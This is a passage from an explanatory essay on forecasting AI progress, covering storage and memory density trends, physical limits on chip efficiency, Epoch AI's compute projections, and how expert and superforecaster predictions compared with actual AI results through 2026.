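Lauhoff and Shahidi work for IBM, which sells tape, but the tape roadmap deserves more trust because bits on tape are still so large that manufacturers can shrink them for years before heat becomes a problem. The disk roadmap may also prove accurate, now that heat-assisted drives are on sale. Lantz expected them to reach 50 TB by 2028, and TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026) suggests he may have been slightly too cautious.

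### Flash memory

Forecasters underestimated flash memory, which stores bits as electric charge and has no moving parts. In 2005 Kryder expected small hard drives to replace it in phones and cameras, and the average American to soon use 10 to 20 disk drives regularly. The Register (2014) pointed out that flash had replaced small hard drives instead. The 2009 news feature also reported that flash would reach its technical limits before 2020.

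Stacking flash cells in layers let manufacturers keep increasing density despite the limit on shrinking the cells, whereas disks can store data only on their flat surfaces. Per terabyte, flash cost nearly ten times as much as disk in 2009 but less than five times as much in 2024 ($75 against $16). The shortage has since widened the gap again. Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%* cites an estimate that flash drives now cost about 20 times as much as hard drives.

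### Working memory and Kurzweil's forecast

Working memory, or DRAM, holds the data that a processor is using. It stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) describes capacitors about 1,000 nanometres tall and only tens of nanometres wide, each holding about 40,000 electrons. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to renew it as often as every 32 milliseconds. When the chip reads a bit, the wire connected to the capacitor dilutes the signal about fivefold. A smaller capacitor would hold less charge and produce an even weaker signal.

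Patel and his co-authors say that density only doubled in the previous decade, compared with about a hundredfold increase per decade at its peak. ALLPCB, an electronics supplier, gives a growth rate equivalent to eightfold per decade, but for prototypes. The decline in DRAM prices has also slowed. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that the price fell tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, but that at the rate since 2010, a tenfold fall would take about 14 years.

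Kurzweil didn't foresee this slowdown. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated a person's functional memory at 10¹³ bits, or 1,250 gigabytes, and expected $1,000 to buy that much working memory by about 2018. At the $3 to $5 per gigabyte that Patel and his co-authors report for the years after 2016, that much would have cost $3,750 to $6,250. A hard drive of that size cost about $20 at the average price in 2024, but hard drives are far too slow to serve as working memory.

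Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns only partly fits data storage. Manufacturers developed layered flash and heat-assisted recording, but heat-assisted recording came more than a decade too late to prevent a slowdown in hard drives. No replacement has yet restored the old growth rate for working memory.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

RAM has become even more expensive since 2025. Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, tracks a memory kit that cost $2.69 per gigabyte in September 2025 and $11.56 in March 2026. At the March price, Kurzweil's 1,250 gigabytes would cost about $14,500.

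The main cause of the rise in memory prices is demand from AI data centres. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from working memory rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%. So the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level.

*Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) explains why slow density growth makes shortages worse. When density grew quickly, manufacturers could get many more bits from the same factories, and falling costs offset some of the price rises. Now they depend more on new factories, which take years to build. Earlier booms ended within a year or two because manufacturers built too much capacity, but Patel, Wang and Xie expect this one to last longer. *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a forecast that prices will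 rise more slowly during 2027, which would still leave them above today's level.

### What storage and memory limit in AI

People have kept storing more data despite slower growth in disk density, because they can buy more drives. Between 2012 and 2024, the total capacity shipped grew by 10% a year for hard drives and 33% a year for flash. Seagate's shipments of high-capacity drives, mostly for data centres, rose by 40% in its latest financial year, from 497 to 695 million TB.

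Disk space is not a serious limit on training a language model. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, takes up 60 TB at four bytes per token, which fits on two of Seagate's largest drives. AI companies still buy enormous numbers of drives because video needs far more space and they also keep logs, outputs and saved copies of their models. But they can usually pay for more capacity without waiting for denser disks.

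Working memory is a tighter constraint. To generate text, an AI chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. It also stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, which take up more space as the conversation gets longer. The chip therefore needs large, fast memory. Manufacturers provide it by stacking memory chips beside the processor, but this memory costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary working memory. Patel and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that it accounted for at least half the cost of making Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

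Developers can spread a large model across many chips, so scarce memory raises the cost of AI without setting a fixed limit on its abilities. AI improved greatly during the decade when memory density barely doubled. But the cost of memory now affects how much computing power companies can buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that working memory and flash will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

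Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张* (2026), Nvidia is considering a version of an upcoming AI chip with eight layers of memory per stack instead of twelve. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips.

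## Physical limits and forecasts of computing power

Processors reached a limit in the mid-2000s, a few years before growth in disk density slowed, and shrinking their transistors has since saved less power than it used to. But the computing power used to train AI has grown faster than ever, because companies buy far more chips, run them for longer and use much more electricity. Forecasts of AI that rely on computing power therefore depend on spending and electricity supply as well as on physics.

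### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years, and people usually mean this later rate when they refer to Moore's law. The law covers only how many transistors, or electrical switches, fit on a chip.

A separate rule, Dennard scaling, covered speed and power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how engineers could shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to:

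capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage to 70% of their old values. Its capacitance, the charge it needs for each volt, also falls to 70%. The square of its voltage falls to 49%, and it can switch 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Multiplying these three factors gives its new power use, which is 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 49%, of the old. Its area also falls to 49%, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster, without using more power.

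This stopped working around 2005 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows as the voltage needed to turn it on falls. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering that voltage by 60 millivolts makes the leak ten times larger. Supply voltages had fallen to about 1 volt by then, and chips still run at roughly 0.7 volts (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*).

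Without lower voltages, faster switching meant more heat. Intel had expected the design of its Pentium 4 processor, launched in 2000, to eventually reach 10 gigahertz (10 billion cycles per second), but the fastest version ran at 3.8. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, runs at only 1.83 gigahertz but is far more powerful because its 80 billion transistors do a huge number of calculations at once. This suits AI, since neural networks mostly need multiplications that a chip can do in parallel.

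### Growth per joule and per dollar

The studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in calculations per joule, doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. Leading AI chips have improved somewhat faster, doubling their efficiency every two years according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs.

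Growth in computing per dollar has not slowed in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that computing per dollar from AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on another Epoch AI study, reports that the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001, which is equivalent to a 51% annual gain in computing per dollar.

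| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per joule | 1946–2000 | 59% | 1.5 years |
| Calculations per joule | Since 2000 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Calculations per joule, leading AI chips | Up to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| Computing per dollar | 1940–2001 | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips | Since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The last figure covers only three years. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips. People who rent chips have not always benefited, since hourly rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

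### Landauer's limit

The hardest limit on ordinary computing comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvins, slightly above room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2.) Erasing a bit sets it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. The disorder the bit loses must go into the surroundings as heat. A computer could in principle avoid this by never erasing anything, but not by using better transistors. Commercial chips erase bits constantly.

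An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one calculation with 16-bit numbers, about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Each calculation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but still far too large for Landauer's limit to stop progress soon.

### The practical limit for today's kind of chip

Ho and colleagues estimated a much closer limit for chips of the present type. They added up the least energy that a calculation with 4-bit numbers could need, in three steps:

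1. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. Allowing for other published estimates, they put the energy of one switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules.
2. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about 10% switch at any time. That makes at least 30 switches per calculation, or up to 3,000 once control circuits are included.
3. Each switch also charges a wire. The energy this takes depends on the wire's length, its capacitance per metre and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, but wires could get shorter, and the voltage might fall to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

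They then drew many random values from these ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit calculations per joule. A 16-bit calculation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ of the 16-bit calculations used to rate the H100 per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

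The estimate leaves out chips that send signals as light, calculate inside the memory or avoid erasing bits. A new method could get past this limit, but it might come late, as heat-assisted recording did.

### The cost of moving data

Even this estimate assumes that data travels only the short distances inside the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Real chips spend much more energy fetching numbers from elsewhere:

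| Operation | Approximate energy (trillionths of a joule) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit calculation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 |
| Reading one bit from working memory | 5 |

Reading a 16-bit number from working memory takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, more than 500 times as much as using it in a calculation. Designers reduce this energy use by using each number many times before fetching the next one. That is easier in training, which handles many pieces of text together, than in writing a single answer one word at a time. A chip that does more calculations per second may therefore be little better at running a chatbot.

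Counting only raw calculations can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for raw 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold.

### How long until the ceiling

If efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time left is:

years to the ceiling = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

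If efficiency can still improve by a factor of 207, it can double about 7.7 more times (log₂ 207 ≈ 7.7). At two years per doubling, that would take about 15 years.

| Headroom over the H100 | Doublings left | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 times (one standard deviation lower) | 5.4 | 11 | 14 |
| 207 times (central estimate) | 7.7 | 15 | 21 |
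| 1,040 times (one standard deviation higher) | 10.0 | 20 | 27 |

On the central estimate, progress from the H100's launch in 2022 would reach the ceiling between about 2037 and 2043. A fivefold error in the headroom would move that date by only five or six years, for the same reason that Kurzweil's date depended little on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Progress would probably slow before the ceiling, since the last improvements are likely to be the hardest.

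Computing could keep getting cheaper for some time after energy efficiency stopped improving. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became ten times cheaper but no more energy-efficient, electricity would make up half the cost of computing. Chip prices could keep falling after that, but the price of computing could not fall below the cost of the electricity.

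### More chips, more money and more electricity

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given about an eightfold increase over six years.

Higher spending accounts for nearly 80% of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for better value per dollar. Some of the money pays for longer training. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It thinks runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

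The rest pays for larger data centres. Analysts often express a data centre's computing capacity as the number of H100 chips that would match it. The largest single site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 1.5 million in November 2026. OpenAI's total electrical capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

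Someone who forecast AI progress from Moore's law alone would have badly underestimated the computing power available by 2026. But spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long, while the transistor trend lasted for decades.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing by about four times a year until the end of the decade. It measures their size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication. For each of four possible constraints, the researchers estimated the largest run that would be feasible in 2030:

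| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a question of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model. Training processes data in batches, one after another, and latency sets a minimum time for each batch. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each one.

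The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

Their power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, so the full set needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit calculations to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

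This was a forecast of what would be technically possible. The researchers mostly left open whether companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

### The forecast so far

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is growth of almost exactly fourfold per year. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would come in late 2029. However, developers now publish few such figures, so the list may be missing larger runs.

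Electricity has been less of an obstacle than many people feared. The largest sites had reached about 1 GW by 2026, the bottom of the range forecast for 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an Epoch AI projection from April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by June 2030. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has since doubled every ten months. At that rate, a site would reach 9 GW in late 2028.

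Construction has also been faster than some analysts expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that bigger data centres would take longer to build, and gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to be running 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. But the site isn't finished, and one would most expect the planning fallacy in forecasts of when building projects will be completed.

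OpenAI has also forecast its own construction, and expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold annually. It tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so the company's record supports the forecast, although adding 10 GW in two years is a much bigger job than adding 1.7 GW, as it did in the previous two.

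Money and chips look like tighter constraints. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's computing power has grown faster, about fourfold a year, because the company has taken a larger share of the world's chips, which it can't do indefinitely. If two companies hold 20% of the world's computing power and their combined total grows a third faster than the world total, they will hold more than 80% within about five years.

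After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of the US economy, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest cloud companies were on course to be investing more than their operations bring in by the end of 2026. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would rise to over $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy. The article concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. The dashboard nevertheless says current trends appear set to continue through 2030, so Epoch AI's publications differ on how soon a slowdown is likely.

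### Better methods as a substitute for hardware

Developers can also get more from the same hardware. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures this by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% after adjusting for guessing (about 81% correct answers) on a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

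Cheaper chips explain little of the price cut. If computing per dollar improves by 1.49 times a year, a factor of nearly nine is left to explain. Better training methods and smaller models account for some of it, and thinner profit margins may too. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the article that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the cut.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate the effect of better methods on AI prices from the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. It attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better methods. At that rate, one year of better methods saves as much money as nearly three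 years of progress in AI chips.

Benchmarks probably overstate the savings for real work, because developers may train models for the tests and few users switch to the cheapest suitable model every month. The savings also apply to matching old results, while the cost of training the leading models is still rising. Researchers usually need a lot of computing power to find better methods, so a shortage of chips could slow that progress too. But a forecaster who treats a limit on chips as a limit on AI leaves out better methods, one of the largest sources of improvement.

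### Ignored limits and false limits

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 2000, extending the historical trend in energy efficiency would have given a forecast of a 26,000-fold improvement by 2022, but progress slowed and the improvement was about 280-fold. The old trend would have reached 280-fold in 2012, ten years earlier. Intel's forecast of a 10-gigahertz processor and Kurzweil's formula for computing per dollar were similar errors.

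Others predicted limits that chip makers later exceeded. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, of the California Institute of Technology, calculated from the physics of transistors that a square centimetre of silicon could hold at most 10 to 100 million of them. An H100 has about 10 billion per square centimetre. Their limit was still bold for its time, when a chip held only a few thousand transistors. A forecaster who relied on it would have correctly expected enormous progress for the next 25 years.

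In the early 2000s, the chip industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would soon account for most of a processor's power use. By 2014, one study put the share at under 2%. Manufacturers had switched to transistors that leak far less, in which the control electrode surrounds a raised fin on three sides. Ho and colleagues calculated that 80 billion transistors of the older kind could leak 520 watts, while the same number with fins would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

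Leakage ended the rise in clock speeds, so the people who ignored it were wrong about that one measure. Those who expected it to stop progress overlooked other ways engineers could improve a chip. Both groups could have been right about the physics and still misjudged how useful computers would become.

Some forecasts of limits are too vague to score. In 2005 Michael Frank put the maximum efficiency of "current technology" at around 10 billion high-precision calculations per joule. The H100 performs about 50 billion, but it isn't clear whether a chip made 17 years later counts as the same technology, and Frank gave no range of uncertainty. Nobody seems to have collected and graded such forecasts systematically, so we can't tell from these cases which error is more common.

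For AI, the timing of a slowdown may matter more than the final limit. If growth in computing power drops sharply around 2030 because of its cost, each year after the drop will add less to the chance of a breakthrough than the years before the drop did. A forecaster who expects AGI to come mainly from larger training runs should then give the late 2020s more weight than the 2030s, and should forecast a much later date if AGI hasn't arrived before growth slows.

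## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI, checked against results

Since 2021, researchers have asked specialists, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts of AI progress, then compared the forecasts with what happened. On most of the AI questions that now have answers, the forecasters underestimated progress.

Forecasts of a benchmark score at a set date are the fairest test of bias, because the score can turn out higher or lower than expected. We can't tell that a forecast of when a milestone will arrive was too early until the forecast date has passed.

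### Early benchmark contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best system at the time could solve about 7% of them. The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

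On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress on a video benchmark was slightly faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast only on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a system can still recognise images altered to fool it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

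By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
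| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Rapid progress in language models caused all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on green technology, where they expected too much progress, so they did not underrate new technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more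 accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Most of the questions were not about AI, and many were about things that change slowly, which favours simple rules.

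### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. If enthusiasts for AI habitually expect too much, it should have shown in this group. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

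| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
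| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters had expected very fast progress, including a rise of more than 35 percentage points on OSWorld, and progress was mostly as fast as they expected.

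The forecasters did worst on revenue, which they underestimated partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and was out of date. By December the combined total was about $6.4 billion. But many of those who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. By contrast, the forecasters greatly overestimated how many Americans would worry about technology.

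The survey also covered the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy level would, and both did. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which also happened. A model could reach the high level either by devising new kinds of threat, which many forecasters had argued AI would struggle to do, or by helping people with only basic training to make a weapon.

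### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. However, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

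The forecasts of METR's time horizon are based on a larger set of tasks. When the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

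The experts' median date for the horizon to reach eight hours was 2030, which is hard to reconcile with their forecast for December. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts seem to have extended the trend for a few months and then assumed that doubling would take roughly three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

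The panel's date for AGI is much later. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

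People could easily misread 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

On a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, the total reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate because the total combines median answers to separate questions.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. They rated it on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

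One of LEAP's earlier results caused a dispute over wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked respondents what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. It then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is different from a probability, because someone who was certain that progress would be slow would still answer 23% for rapid progress if they expected 23% of the panel to choose it by mistake. After readers complained, the institute corrected its report and its launch article, *Introducing LEAP*.

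The ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

### When AI will out-forecast people

LEAP's panel has also predicted when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that the institute runs. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that many of the superforecasters who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI, partly because access to data matters more than judgment on many of its questions.

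Commentators disagreed more widely. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a podcast in which Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), people who simply extended the trend had long expected AI to pass the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

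The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences between the questions. In a more direct contest on Metaculus, ten professionals beat the ten best AI entries by 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant difference (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Cowen was therefore much closer than Silver. AI has not clearly beaten the superforecasters yet, so LEAP's dates could still prove too early or too late.

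### Large surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is by Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (AI Impacts, 2024). The 2023 round drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the latest large survey, although its answers predate most of the progress described above.

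Each round asked nearly the same question in two ways. Some researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Round | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation |
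|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when AI could do every task was about 2061. It hardly changed in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release.

The gap between the columns is larger than any change over time. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the 2023 round put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks. People may picture a laboratory when they read about tasks, and hospitals and courtrooms when they read about occupations. Even with a single definition, the answer moved by 10 to 15 years depending on whether researchers asked, for instance, for the year with a 50% chance of success or for the chance of success within 20 years. Wording can't explain the change from 2060 to 2047, because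 it was the same in both rounds, but a single survey date such as 2047 is much less precise than it looks.

A few of the 2016 forecasts can already be checked. The researchers' median date for AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but chatbots were doing so by about the end of 2022. Their median date for AI that could drive a truck as well as a person was 2027, which may prove too early.

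### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines in a language that computers can check. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Forecasters had expected a proof much later:

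| Forecaster and date of forecast | Expected year | Years too late |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, November 2025 | 2059 | 33 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2040s | 14–23 |
| The mathematician Terence Tao, about October 2026 | 2050 | 24 |
| Metaculus users, days before the announcement | 2035 | 9 |
| Founders of the AI mathematics company Harmonic, undated | 2029 | 3 |

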